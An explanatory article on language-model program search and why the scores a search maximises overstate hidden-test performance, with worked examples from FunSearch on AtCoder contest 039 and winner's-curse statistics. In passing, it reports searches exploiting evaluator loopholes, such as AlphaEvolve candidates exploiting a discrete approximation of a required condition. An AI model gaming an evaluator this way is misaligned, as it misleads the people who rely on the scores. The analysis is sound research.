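# Visible scores and hidden tests in program search with language models

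## How program search works and why it involves two scores

In program search, a language model proposes variants of a program, a separate piece of code called the evaluator runs each variant and returns a numerical score, and the model builds its next variants from those that scored highest. Researchers have used this method to find mathematical constructions, scheduling rules and faster code for graphics processors. It suits tasks where a good answer is hard to find but easy to check, because the evaluator may have to run thousands or millions of times.

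The score that guides the search often differs from the one that matters in the end. A company that uses the loop to write a rule for loading trucks will score the candidates on past orders, then use the winner on future ones. The winner's visible score, which the search maximised, can differ a good deal from its hidden score, which is measured on inputs or by a scoring procedure that the search never used.

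Four systems come up repeatedly in work on the subject. Google DeepMind published FunSearch in December 2023. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes using it to evolve one short Python function at a time, with on the order of a million samples from the model. Its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and uses only thousands of samples, according to a comparison in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025). The developer codelion released OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve, in a forum post on 20 May 2025 (*Show HN*). The Japanese company Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve, which is designed to use few samples, in September 2025. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reports a record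 circle packing after only 150 samples.

### One round of the loop

FunSearch is the simplest of the four to follow, and its run on online bin packing is a convenient example. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule must put each into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. The researchers wrote most of the program by hand and left one function for the model to evolve. This function takes an item and the space left in each bin, and returns a priority for every bin. The program then puts the item into the bin with the highest priority.

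FunSearch stores programs in separate populations, called islands, so that one early success cannot crowd out every other approach. In each round, it picks an island at random and draws two programs from it. It favours higher-scoring programs, with the odds of a draw proportional to exp(score/T), and a lower T strengthens this preference. Among programs with identical results, it favours shorter ones. It then puts the two programs in a prompt, with the lower-scoring one labelled version 0 and the higher-scoring one version 1, followed by the header of an empty version 2. The language model writes the missing body.

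The evaluator then runs the new function on a set of inputs, in this case a batch of generated packing problems. It discards programs that crash, return invalid output or exceed the time or memory limits. It combines each remaining program's results into one score, usually the mean, and FunSearch stores the program and its score in the program's island. Every four hours, FunSearch clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

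Later systems keep the same cycle but change its parts. In ShinkaEvolve, the model may edit a few lines, rewrite the program or merge two programs, and the prompt also includes the parent's performance figures and written feedback. One of its selection schemes picks the program at rank r with probability proportional to r^(−α). When α is zero, every program is equally likely to be picked, and as α grows, the scheme approaches always picking the top-ranked program.

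In *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator returns a validity check, a fitness value and some further metrics for each candidate program. At the end, the search gives the user the candidate with the highest fitness, a step the paper writes as an argmax. So the search uses the same number to choose which programs survive, which ones go into prompts and which one the user receives. Any edit that raises this number gets the same reward, whether it makes the program better at the task or only better on the inputs used for scoring.

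### The gap in symbols

Call one concrete input an instance. The search scores each program p on n instances, x₁ to xₙ, with a scoring rule s. The visible score is the average:

V(p) = [s(p, x₁) + … + s(p, xₙ)] / n

Now write g for the rule that counts in the end, and D′ for the distribution of the inputs on which it counts. The hidden score H(p) is the average of g over D′, which the formulas below write as avg(g, D′). The gap is

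G(p) = V(p) − H(p)

with both scores on the same scale. A real hidden test has a finite number of instances, so it only estimates H(p). If those instances are a fair draw from D′, the error has no tendency to flatter p, since nobody chose p by looking at them.

One more ingredient splits the gap into its causes. Let D be the distribution that produced the visible instances. Then

G(p) = [V(p) − avg(s, D)] + [avg(s, D) − avg(s, D′)] + [avg(s, D′) − avg(g, D′)]

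The quantities in the middle cancel, so the three brackets add up exactly for every program. The first bracket is the *instance term*: how much better p does on the particular visible instances than on the average instance from the same source. Next comes the *distribution term*, which compares that source with the source of the hidden inputs. The last bracket, the *scoring-rule term*, holds the inputs fixed and compares the evaluator's rule with the rule that counts. (If somebody picked the visible instances by hand, D is partly a matter of judgement, and so is the line between the instance term and the distribution term.)

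A toy example small enough to check on paper shows all three. The task is to tell whether a whole number is prime. The visible instances are five numbers from 1 to 20: 3, 4, 9, 12 and 13. The evaluator gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. The search returns program A, which outputs "prime" for 2 and for every odd number except 9. This is a poor rule, but the exception for 9 lets it get all five right, for a visible score of 100%.

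Program A scores 90% on the full range from 1 to 20, failing on 1 and 15. The instance term is 10 points because the patch, which makes an exception for 9, adds 20 points on the five visible numbers but only 5 on the full range.

Suppose next that the numbers in use run from 1 to 100. Odd numbers that are not prime are more common among larger numbers, so A fails on 25 of the hundred and its score drops to 75%. The distribution term is therefore 15 points. Suppose finally that a wrong answer in use does as much harm as a right one does good, so the appropriate scoring rule subtracts a point for each mistake. With 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, A scores 50%, and the scoring-rule term is 25 points. The whole gap is 10 + 15 + 25 = 50 points.

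Scoring rules fail in less artificial ways too. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve some mathematical problems with a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive, but the evaluator tested a discrete approximation of that condition. The search found candidates that exploited the difference.

### When the gap changes the choice

A 50-point gap is a problem for anyone who publishes the score of 100. For someone who only has to choose a program, whether the gap matters depends on the other candidates. Suppose program B outputs "prime" for every number not divisible by 2 or 3.

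| Score in % | Program A | Program B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The five visible numbers, evaluator's rule | 100 | 80 |
| All numbers from 1 to 20, evaluator's rule | 90 | 85 |
| All numbers from 1 to 100, evaluator's rule | 75 | 88 |
| All numbers from 1 to 100, rule that counts | 50 | 76 |

The search keeps A even though B is better on the inputs that matter, which is a rank reversal. B's gap is only 4 points, the sum of −5, −3 and +12. Negative terms like the first two can occur for any program that was unlucky in its visible instances or suits the later inputs better. A still leads on the full range from 1 to 20, and the order changes only when the range does, so a larger sample from the same source would probably have led to the same wrong choice.

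A line of algebra gives the exact condition. For any two programs,

H(A) − H(B) = [V(A) − V(B)] − [G(A) − G(B)]

The size of the gap between visible and hidden scores is a poor guide to whether the search picked the right program. If A leads on the visible score, the hidden order reverses when A's gap exceeds B's by more than that lead. Here the lead is 20 points and the gaps differ by 46, so the order reverses. If an evaluator scored every candidate 30 points too high, the gap would be large, but the order would stay the same and the search would still pick the right program. When two candidates are only half a point apart on the visible score, they can swap order because of a difference in gaps too small to notice in a headline figure.

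### One fixed input, or many still to come

For some problems, the visible instance is the whole distribution, so the instance term and the distribution term are both zero. The circle-packing task in Lange and colleagues, for example, asks for 26 circles inside a unit square, without overlaps, such that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The user wants the arrangement, and needs nothing more from the program once a reliable check has confirmed that no circles overlap. Only the scoring-rule term can still cause a problem, for example if the evaluator tolerates a slight overlap. It would be odd to call a close fit to this one input overfitting, because fitting it as closely as possible is the task.

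The FunSearch result on cap sets is similar. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three vectors sum to zero modulo 3. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any known before, but only in four of 140 runs. That success rate would be worrying in a scheduling tool, but for a fixed input one success is enough, because anyone can check the 512 vectors without knowing how they were found.

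Task families are different because new inputs will come. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve in two modes, one for a single problem size and one for a whole family. In "search mode", each program is a search procedure with a fixed time budget, say 100 seconds. Its score is the score of the best object it finds for one problem size, and that object is the result that is kept. In "generalizer mode", the program has to work for any size n, and the evaluator tests it over a range of sizes. For Kakeya sets, which are sets over a finite field that contain a line in every direction, the score was the average normalised size over many large primes or prime powers.

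Even when a program is scored on a range of test values, the search can favor methods that work only on those values. When the researchers had AlphaEvolve reproduce a published construction for Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets, it also improved the construction slightly, using small heuristics that "happen to work well for small primes". Mathematics, unlike most fields, can replace the hidden test with a proof, which establishes the result for every prime it covers, including those never tested. For one Kakeya construction, two other AI systems supplied a proof and then a computer-checked version of it.

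Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested their evolved bin-packing rule on new instances. The search had used generated problems with as many items as those in OR1, the smallest of four standard benchmark sets. On OR1 itself, the evolved rule used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, compared with 5.81% for "best fit", the usual rule, which places each item in the fullest bin that still has room. On OR4, which has the most items, the figures were 2.47% and 4.94%. The evolved rule's lead grew on problems with more items than those used in the search, so a change of distribution does not necessarily hurt performance.

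### How AtCoder and ALE-Bench score programs

Programming contests already score programs on hidden tests. AtCoder, a Japanese company, holds its AtCoder Heuristic Contest 10 to 18 times a year, each time with a new optimisation problem that has no known exact solution, such as planning delivery routes. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring. Contestants receive a generator for making as many practice inputs as they like. When they submit a program, AtCoder runs it on 50 to 300 hidden cases and immediately shows the score.

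In long contests, which last one to two weeks, that ranking is provisional. Under AtCoder's rules for contest 025, a larger "system test" after the close scores only each contestant's last submission that compiled, and it uses none of the provisional inputs. Contestants must wait 30 minutes between submissions, which limits how often they can consult the provisional cases. Short contests last about four hours and normally have no second set of cases, so the leaderboard at the end is the result. Contest 006, for instance, used 100 cases and counted each contestant's highest score. In contest 032, also a short one, the wait between submissions was five minutes. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the two-day final of 2026, in which an OpenAI agent played an exhibition match against the human finalists, followed the system-test rule.

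Ordinary contestants may not run program search during a contest. AtCoder had already prohibited automated loops that use a solution's scores to improve it, and its *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) also bars nearly all generative AI from short contests from 29 August. ALE-Bench, which Sakana AI built with AtCoder, makes it possible to run the loop on problems from 40 past contests instead. A "lite" version covers ten.

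ALE-Bench's public evaluation runs a program on 50 fixed cases (five in the lite version). The AI system under test can use it as often as time allows and can generate more cases for itself. The private evaluation happens once and ends the session. It uses the cases that decided the original contest, typically hundreds for a short contest and thousands for a long one. The lite version uses only the first tenth of these. ALE-Bench then calculates where the program would have placed among the human entrants. For short contests, the comparison slightly favours the humans, who could see their scores on the deciding cases and resubmit.

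The public and private cases come from the same generator, so the distribution term is zero by design. For most problems, both scores are also sums over the cases, so only the instance term remains after dividing each sum by its number of cases. For a few problems, the scoring rules differ, because the public evaluation returns raw scores while the final ranking uses relative ones. Contest 025 ranks all participants on each case and adds up the ranks, and contests 016 and 017 measure each entry against the best one on that case. A program that gains a lot on a few high-scoring cases and loses a little on all the others can therefore raise its raw total and still fall in the final ranking.

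Lange and colleagues used the lite version this way, with the public score as the fitness for 50 generations and one submission of the best program to the private cases. A rising public score in such a run does not guarantee a higher private score. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) found that the private score on one problem rose with OpenEvolve but fell with ShinkaEvolve, even though ShinkaEvolve's public score had risen.

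## A worked case: FunSearch on an AtCoder contest

One early study gives enough numbers to calculate the gap between visible and hidden scores by hand. In *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming*, Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) applied FunSearch to two programming contests, one whose inputs were public from the start and one whose ranking was decided on private inputs.

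The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, split the work much as in the bin-packing example. For each problem they wrote a greedy algorithm by hand, which they call the backbone. It builds a solution by always taking the step that looks best at that moment. FunSearch then evolved the scoring function that rates each possible step. Gemini 1.5 Flash 002, a general-purpose language model, wrote the new versions of that function.

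### Hash Code, where the inputs were known

Hash Code was a Google contest in which teams of two to four people received an optimisation problem with its input files and had four hours to submit the best outputs they could find. Nobody would run a team's program on other inputs, so Veličković and colleagues treated each input file as a separate problem and used the contest points on that file as the fitness. The instance and distribution terms of the gap are zero here, and the scoring-rule term is also zero if the researchers copied the contest's scoring correctly.

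The 2018 round shows that the reason a score goes up matters little in such a contest. The task was to assign rides to a fleet of self-driving cars. The starting function took the first feasible ride on the list and rejected any ride that would have made the car wait. It scored 3,528,556 points on an input file called "metropolis". After two hours, FunSearch had found a function that let cars wait and preferred rides that began nearby, which raised the score to 11,739,630.

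A much longer search reached 12,296,845 points with a function full of odd constants. It gives a bonus of 20,000 to rides with little time to spare, but only before time step 3,600 or after time step 20,900. One line seems meant to add 2,000 to the score, but a typo leaves it with no effect. The constants are probably specific to this file, whereas letting cars wait would help almost any fleet. The last 5% still mattered in the contest, because only points on the known files counted.

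The group ran the method on all eight qualification rounds from 2015 to 2022. The evolved functions would have put the group in the top 1% of teams every time, and ahead of the winning team in five rounds. With the starting functions, the same backbones never reached the top 1% or the finals. Two hours of search would have been enough to reach the finals in six of the eight rounds, and would have left a team two hours to write the backbone.

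These were old contests, so Gemini may have seen solutions to them during training. The researchers thought this mattered little, because the prompt contained only the backbone and earlier scoring functions, not the task description, and most of the best functions came from chains of at least 10 to 30 edits. To check, they added a contest held after the model's release.

### AHC 039, where the inputs were private

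AtCoder Heuristic Contest 039 (AHC 039) took place on 10 November 2024. Its task, "Purse Seine Fishing", gives a map with two kinds of points, mackerels and sardines. The program must enclose some of them in a net, which is a polygon with only horizontal and vertical edges. Each mackerel inside the net adds one to the score, and each sardine subtracts one. The rules limit the number of corners and the total length of the net, so a program cannot just trace a line around every mackerel.

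Contestants knew how AtCoder generates the maps, with each kind of fish in random clusters, but they did not have the maps that would decide the ranking. Veličković and colleagues expected this to be harder for FunSearch than Hash Code, because "its internal fitness function will not correspond to the actual evaluation". They used the procedure in the task description to generate 150 maps, and the search used the total score on these as its fitness.

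The backbone divides the map into square cells. It starts the net with one cell and keeps adding others, keeping the net in one piece. The starting function rates each cell by its mackerels minus its sardines and ignores which cells are already in the net. In several places, the backbone overwrites its own data so that evolved code cannot tamper with it, which slows the program.

The researchers ran the search with several cell sizes, and the best function came from cells measuring 2,000 by 2,000. It differs from the starting function in several ways:

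- It counts a sardine in the cell as 1.3 times as bad as a mackerel is good.
- It adds a weighted sum over the cells up to 15 rows and columns away, in which near cells count for more and a sardine costs 1.6.
- It prefers cells that touch many cells already in the net.
- It slightly favours cells near the centre of the map.

Some of this follows from the task. Looking at the neighbourhood makes sense when fish come in clusters, and a compact net uses less of the permitted length. Veličković and colleagues noted that the function relies less on the quirks of its test cases than the Hash Code functions do, since it had to work on 150 maps instead of one file. The values 1.3 and 1.6 are harder to justify. They may suit all such maps, or the search may have kept them because they happened to suit these 150.

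### How far the score fell

The evolved function scored 541,173 on the 150 maps, or 3,607.8 per map. The researchers suspected that some edits had raised the score on those maps without making the function better in general, so they generated 1,500 new maps. The function averaged 3,521.9 on these, with a standard deviation of 424.4 across maps.

The contest used 150 maps, so multiplying the average by 150 gives a comparable total of 528,285. A program's total depends on which 150 maps are used. The standard deviation is 424.4 per map, which makes it 424.4 × √150, or about 5,200, for the total. A range of two standard deviations either way is 528,285 ± 10,397, and a score in that range would have placed from 9th to 17th in the contest.

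The visible total was 12,888 points higher than this estimate. That is 85.9 points per map, or about 2.4%. To judge whether chance alone could explain it, one needs the sampling error of both averages:

- for the 150 visible maps, 424.4 / √150 ≈ 34.7
- for the 1,500 new maps, 424.4 / √1,500 ≈ 11.0
- for the difference between them, √(34.7² + 11.0²) ≈ 36

So the drop is about 2.4 standard errors. If the researchers had picked the function without looking at its score on the 150 maps, a drop this large would have happened by chance only about one time in a hundred.

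The drop looks larger in rank than in points. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) lists the five best human scores in the contest, the fifth of which was 549,746. The visible score of 541,173 is below that but above 538,682, the top of the estimated range, which the FunSearch group placed 9th. It therefore corresponds to a rank between 6th and 9th. A few thousand points matter a lot near the top of the table, where the entries from second to fifth place were all within 7,466 points of each other.

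### Overfitting or an easy set of maps

These figures cannot show how much of the drop came from overfitting. The 150 visible maps may have been easier than average, for example because the mackerels in them were further from the sardines. Almost any program would then have scored higher on them, including one produced without any search.

Scoring the starting program on both sets of maps would have helped to separate the two explanations. Nobody had selected that program for its score on the 150 maps, so if it had averaged 80 points more on them than on the 1,500, the natural explanation would be that the 150 maps were easier. Overfitting would then account for only about 6 points of the 85.9-point drop. If the starting program had scored the same on both sets, overfitting would account for nearly all of the drop.

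This comparison would also be more precise than the one above. Two programs tend to do well or badly on the same maps, so the difference between their scores on each map usually varies less than either score does.

A second difficulty is that the two scores, 541,173 and 528,285, come from different programs. Before the retest, the researchers removed the slow code that protected the backbone's data. They also had the program try four cell sizes (1,500, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000) and keep the best net for each map. This is legitimate in the contest because a program can count the fish in each net before it answers.

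The new program tries four cell sizes, including the original, so it does at least as well as the old one on any map, provided it has time to try them all. The old program would therefore have averaged at most 3,521.9 on the new maps, and its own drop was at least 85.9 points.

The time limit is another reason for caution about the estimated rank. AHC 039 allowed two seconds per map, according to Yuksekgonul and colleagues. The FunSearch group estimated its rank from maps it had generated itself, so the estimate assumes that a program trying four cell sizes would have met AtCoder's limit. Submitting the program to AtCoder's judge, which still accepts entries after a contest ends, would have shown whether it met the limit and where it ranked.

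### Later scores on the same contest

The program still had obvious room to improve. Petr, who reviewed the paper before publication, writes in *Using LLMs in heuristic/marathon/optimization contests* (2024) of being impressed that the group got so far almost entirely with greedy algorithms. They had not used simulated annealing, a standard contest technique that keeps making random changes to a solution and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

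Later systems did use it on AHC 039, and their scores come from AtCoder's own maps. ALE-Agent, a coding agent from the group behind ALE-Bench, wrote a simulated-annealing program that starts from a promising rectangle and moves the edges of the net. The program scored 550,647 out of a possible 750,000 on the 150 official maps (AtCoder submission #65734651), enough for 5th place.

ShinkaEvolve's 50-generation run on ALE-Bench began with ALE-Agent's program. Lange and colleagues describe two main improvements. The program now saves time by storing fish counts for whole regions of the map, and it has a new move that finds a fish on the wrong side of the net and shifts the nearest edge to correct this. They report that the improved program would have come second. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give its score as 558,026, 814 points ahead of the human runner-up. That total appears to cover all 150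 official maps, because the 15 in the private set of ALE-Bench's lite version could yield at most 75,000 points.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues went further with TTT-Discover, which continues to train the language model during the search, so a good score affects the model's weights as well as its next prompt. They also started from ALE-Agent's program, and used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to write 25,600 candidates in 50 rounds. The reward was the score on maps they generated with the public generator. They then submitted the candidate with the best local score to AtCoder, where it earned 567,062 points on the official maps. The same model reached 554,171 with the same number of attempts but no training.

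| Program | Total for 150 maps | Maps that produced the score | Rank it would have earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FunSearch, one cell size | 541,173 | The 150 home-made maps used in the search | 6th to 9th |
| FunSearch, four cell sizes | 528,285 ± 10,397 | 1,500 new home-made maps, scaled to 150 | 9th to 17th |
| ALE-Agent | 550,647 | AtCoder's official maps | 5th |
| ShinkaEvolve | 558,026 | AtCoder's official maps | 2nd |
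| TTT-Discover | 567,062 | AtCoder's official maps | 1st |

Comparisons with the later systems depend heavily on which FunSearch score is used. ALE-Agent leads by 9,474 points over the visible score but by 22,362 over the estimate from new maps. Even the second figure is approximate, since the official maps may have been easier or harder than average. For ShinkaEvolve and TTT-Discover, the gap between visible and hidden scores can't be calculated from the official scores alone, because that also requires the scores on the maps used during each search.

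An official score can also leave a close ranking in doubt. The best human entry scored 566,997, and TTT-Discover beat it by 65 points. The margin is less than half a fish per map, and another 150 maps from the same generator could easily have reversed the order.

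## Why the best visible score overstates the program that earned it

The program with the highest score among many got there partly through quality and partly through luck with the instances, so its score tends to be too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. A program chosen before anyone saw a score doesn't have this bias when it is scored on a random sample of instances. Feeding scores back to the language model can make the bias worse, but it arises even when the model writes every program before any are scored.

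Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, give an example with three options that are each worth zero. Each estimate of their value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than its estimate. This gap shrinks as the true values move apart, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. According to their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed an error in the original simulation, the gap is 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second.

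### How much of the winner's lead is luck

Each of N programs has a visible score V = Q + E. Q is the program's true quality, meaning its average score over all instances from the same source. E is noise, the program's luck on the visible instances, and is the instance term of the gap. We assume that Q is normally distributed across programs with mean μ and standard deviation σ_Q, and that E is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ_E, independent of Q.

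The variance of V is then σ_Q² + σ_E², and the covariance of E with V is σ_E². For normal variables, the best prediction of one from another is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the predictor:

expected E, given V = [σ_E² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)] × (V − μ)

In this model, the other programs' scores add no information about a given program's luck, so the formula also holds for the winner. The expected share of noise in the winner's lead over the average program therefore equals its share of the total variance, regardless of the number of programs.

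The best program's expected lead over the mean visible score grows with the number of programs, N. If visible scores are normally distributed, the expected lead is κ√(σ_Q² + σ_E²), where κ is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of N draws exceeds the mean, and σ_Q and σ_E are the standard deviations of quality and noise. If both are 20 points, visible scores have a standard deviation of 28.3 points, and on average half of any lead is noise.

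| Programs | κ | Winner's expected lead | Part that is noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.51 | 71 points | 35 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 92 points | 46 points |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 109 points | 54 points |

Choosing from more programs makes the winning score less trustworthy but still yields a better program, because half of the winner's lead over the average is real. With 1,000 programs, the winner is truly 46 points better than average, and noise inflates its score by another 46. An evaluator without noise would have found a program 65 points better than average, so noise also lowers the winner's quality by 19 points.

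Scoring each program on four times as many instances would halve the noise to 10 points. The winner's expected lead would fall from 92 to 72 points, but 58 of those would be real. So a less noisy evaluation can lower the winning score while selecting a better program.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to correct each estimate using what is known about the spread of true values. A program's lead over the average is multiplied by the share of score variance that comes from quality. If all programs have the same noise, this shrinks the leads but doesn't change the order. The order can change when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose program A has a lead of 92 points with a noise of 20, and program B has a lead of 70 but ran on four times as many instances, so its noise is 10. If the quality shares are 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, the corrected leads are 46 and 56, and B is the better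 choice.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the formula on written instructions instead of programs. Small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type, producing four versions at a time. The researchers picked the version that scored best on a small set of test items, then scored it on other items. When the first set had 16 items, the winner's lead over the average version on the other items was only 1% to 51% of its lead on the first set, depending on the model and task. Across set sizes from 8 to 256 items, the formula predicted this percentage with an average error of 6.4 percentage points.

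The formula was too optimistic when a few rewrites were disastrously bad. These rewrites increase the variance of quality, so the formula attributes more of the winner's lead to merit, but beating them is no evidence that the winner is better than the other decent candidates. When Hu and Tang replaced the normal curve with the actual spread of results, the average error fell to 3.4 points. When applying the formula to program search, it likewise makes sense to leave out programs that crashed or scored zero.

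In ordinary runs, a loop accepts a rewrite if it beats the current instruction on the small set. For rewrites accepted in the first round, before the loop had used the set for any other decision, the measured gain was too high by an average of 9.1 points with 16 items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. The model's predictions were 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. Its predictions for single tasks were less accurate, sometimes off by several points.

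### Luck that all the programs share

If every program runs on the same instances, part of the luck is shared, as when the maps happen to be easy. Shared luck doesn't change the programs' order or the winner's lead over the average. The wrong program can rank first only because of individual luck, such as a map that happens to suit it and not the others.

The size of this individual part can be estimated from the difference between two programs' scores on each instance. Half the variance of that difference, divided by the number of instances, is the σ_E² that belongs in the formulas above. (The half is there because the difference contains the individual luck of two programs.)

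On AHC 039, the noise in the evolved program's average over 150 maps was about 35 points. If two programs' scores on the same map had a correlation of 0.9, only 11 points of that noise would be specific to each program. If each program were scored on its own 150 maps, the full 35 would be. Luck shared by all the programs still affects the winner's visible score, but it is as likely to lower that score as to raise it.

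In Hu and Tang's runs, 44% to 60% of the error variance in a rewrite's measured gain was specific to that rewrite. All four rewrites shared the rest because they were scored on the same items and compared with the same current instruction.

Running times need extra care because the state of the machine changes between measurements. Pirazzini and Lange (2026), in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models*, used ShinkaEvolve to find faster solvers for a standard data-fitting problem. Each time they evaluated a candidate, they also timed the starting program on the same matrices and used the ratio of the two times. A busy machine slows both programs, so much of its effect cancels in the ratio. They repeated each measurement, took the median ratio for each matrix, and averaged the logarithms of these medians.

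Taking the minimum time is a common way to remove delays caused by other jobs. Pirazzini and Lange avoided it because many of these solvers use random numbers, and the minimum would reward a solver for one lucky draw. Their method doubles the number of runs per candidate. They consider the extra runs unnecessary on a machine with little competing work.

### A bound for any fixed set of programs

The formulas so far give an average and depend on a normal distribution. A different result gives a ceiling for any scores between 0 and 1. Lecture notes from the University of Washington derive it in two steps. For one program, fixed before anyone draws the m instances, Hoeffding's inequality says that the visible score misses the true average by ε or more with a probability of at most 2exp(−2mε²). For N programs, the probability that at least one misses by that much is at most N times as large.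 Setting this probability to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √[ln(2N/δ) / (2m)]

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, all N visible scores are within ε of the programs' true scores. A second set of notes from the University of Washington explains that the bound still applies after selection, because a bound that holds for every program at once also holds for whichever one has the highest visible score.

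For 30,000 programs and δ = 0.05, the margin of error ε is 0.216 with 150 instances and 0.068 with 1,500. For a single program and 150 instances, it is 0.111, so testing 30,000 programs instead of one only about doubles the margin. Because ε depends on the logarithm of the number of programs, even 300 million programs would raise it only to 0.278 with 150 instances.

Real gaps are usually much smaller than the 0.216 margin from Hoeffding's inequality. On AHC 039, the score dropped by 85.9 of roughly 5,000 possible points per map, or 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. The margin is larger partly because the inequality has to cover the noisiest possible case, in which a program scores 0 on half the instances and 1 on the other half, for a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation on AHC 039 was about 0.085. If the averages are close to normal, the same argument with this figure gives a margin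 of 0.037.

The programs in a search are also closely related, and variants that differ in one line tend to be lucky or unlucky on the same instances. In the extreme case, 30,000 copies of one program carry no more risk of a misleading score than the original. The second step of the proof nevertheless adds up the N probabilities as if each program could go wrong on a different set of instances.

The proof requires that the programs be fixed in advance. Someone who has seen the 150 instances can write a program that stores the right answer to each. That program scores 1 on them and may score 0 on everything else, so the first step of the proof fails. A program written in response to visible scores also violates the condition, even though the scores reveal less than the instances do.

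### Program length in place of the number of programs

There is a way to keep the bound when programs respond to earlier scores, which is to apply it to every program that the search could have written. That set doesn't depend on the instances. With an alphabet of 128 characters, there are 128^L texts of length L, and shorter programs fit in if spaces fill the remainder. So ln N becomes L × ln 128, or about 4.85L:

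ε = √[(4.85L + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)]

With δ = 0.05 and 150 instances, the margin ε exceeds 1 once L passes 61 characters, which makes it useless for a score between 0 and 1. With 1,500 instances, the limit is 617 characters.

The bound is tighter for a program that gets every example right. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, give it for yes-or-no tasks. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the candidate with the fewest errors on a sample.) The error rate on new inputs is then at most

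[L × ln|Σ| + ln(2L²/δ)] / m

where |Σ| is the number of symbols in the alphabet. There is no square root, because even a program with a small error rate is unlikely to get through a long run of examples without a mistake.

A perfect visible score is much stronger evidence of accuracy on new inputs for a short program than for a model with millions of parameters. For short reference programs on three tasks, including a primality test, 100,000 examples are enough to guarantee an accuracy of at least 98.5%. Singhal and colleagues also trained a neural network with 75 million parameters on 100,000 examples of each task. The network fitted every example, but on new inputs of length 100 its accuracy was close to 50% on two tasks and 60% on the third, and guessing would give 50%.

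The same reasoning applies to constants in an evolved program. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that a model's description length grows in proportion to its number of parameters and the bits stored for each. A rule whose text is fixed except for twenty three-digit constants could be any of 1,000²⁰ programs, which gives an ε of 0.69 with 150 instances. With one digit per constant, ε is 0.41. This suggests rounding the constants and scoring the program again. If the visible score hardly changes, the rounded version is the safer choice, because its constants have fewer digits with which to fit the instances.

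Counting characters is a crude way to measure that room. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, instead count the bits needed to explain a model to an expert who knows every method from before the test set was created but nothing discovered since. ResNet-152, an image classifier with tens of millions of parameters, needs only 426 bits if the expert already knows the procedures of AlexNet, an earlier network. The exact parameter values don't count, because the expert can train a new copy starting from random values and get a similar result. ResNet-152's measured error on 50,000 test images was 4.49%, and the bound based on this description length puts its true error at no more than 7.39%.

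By this measure, a long program can have a short description if it consists mostly of textbook algorithms. Simulated annealing takes many lines of code but only two words to describe to an expert. Constants that a search tuned on the visible instances add nearly all their digits to the description, because nobody could have guessed them beforehand.

A program can have a high bound without having overfitted, and a simpler program does not always do better on new inputs. *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026) describes a search that prompted language models to use at most three input features. The model gpt-oss-120b kept to this limit, yet the methods evolved with Claude generalised better. The paper conjectures that the language model's prior knowledge helps to keep evolved programs from overfitting. This conjecture would fit Arora and Zhang's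 way of counting, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

### Random sampling against evolution

Singhal and colleagues built a search that meets the condition of the first bound because the language model gets no feedback. The model reads 100 labelled examples and writes up to five programs. The evaluator then runs them on another 100 examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Choosing among k programs on m examples this way adds at most 2√[ln(4k/δ)/(2m)] to the error rate. The factor of 2 is needed because the chosen program may score better than its true performance, and the best program may score worse than its own. For five programs, 100 examples and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.35.

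The results were far better than this guarantee. With GPT-5-Thinking, which could run code while working, the chosen programs were right on all 10,000 new inputs in ten of thirteen tasks. The guarantee has to allow for noise, but a program that implements the correct rule is right on every instance, so it has none.

In a short 2025 workshop paper, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues tested how well program search works without feedback. They sampled programs independently from a language model and kept the best. On nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, this method matched AlphaEvolve on two and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

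The fuller study, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), is less favourable to pure random sampling. It gave each method $20 per problem and adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings to improve its results. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. A second simple method, which shows the model a few randomly chosen programs from the previous round with their scores, did so on six.

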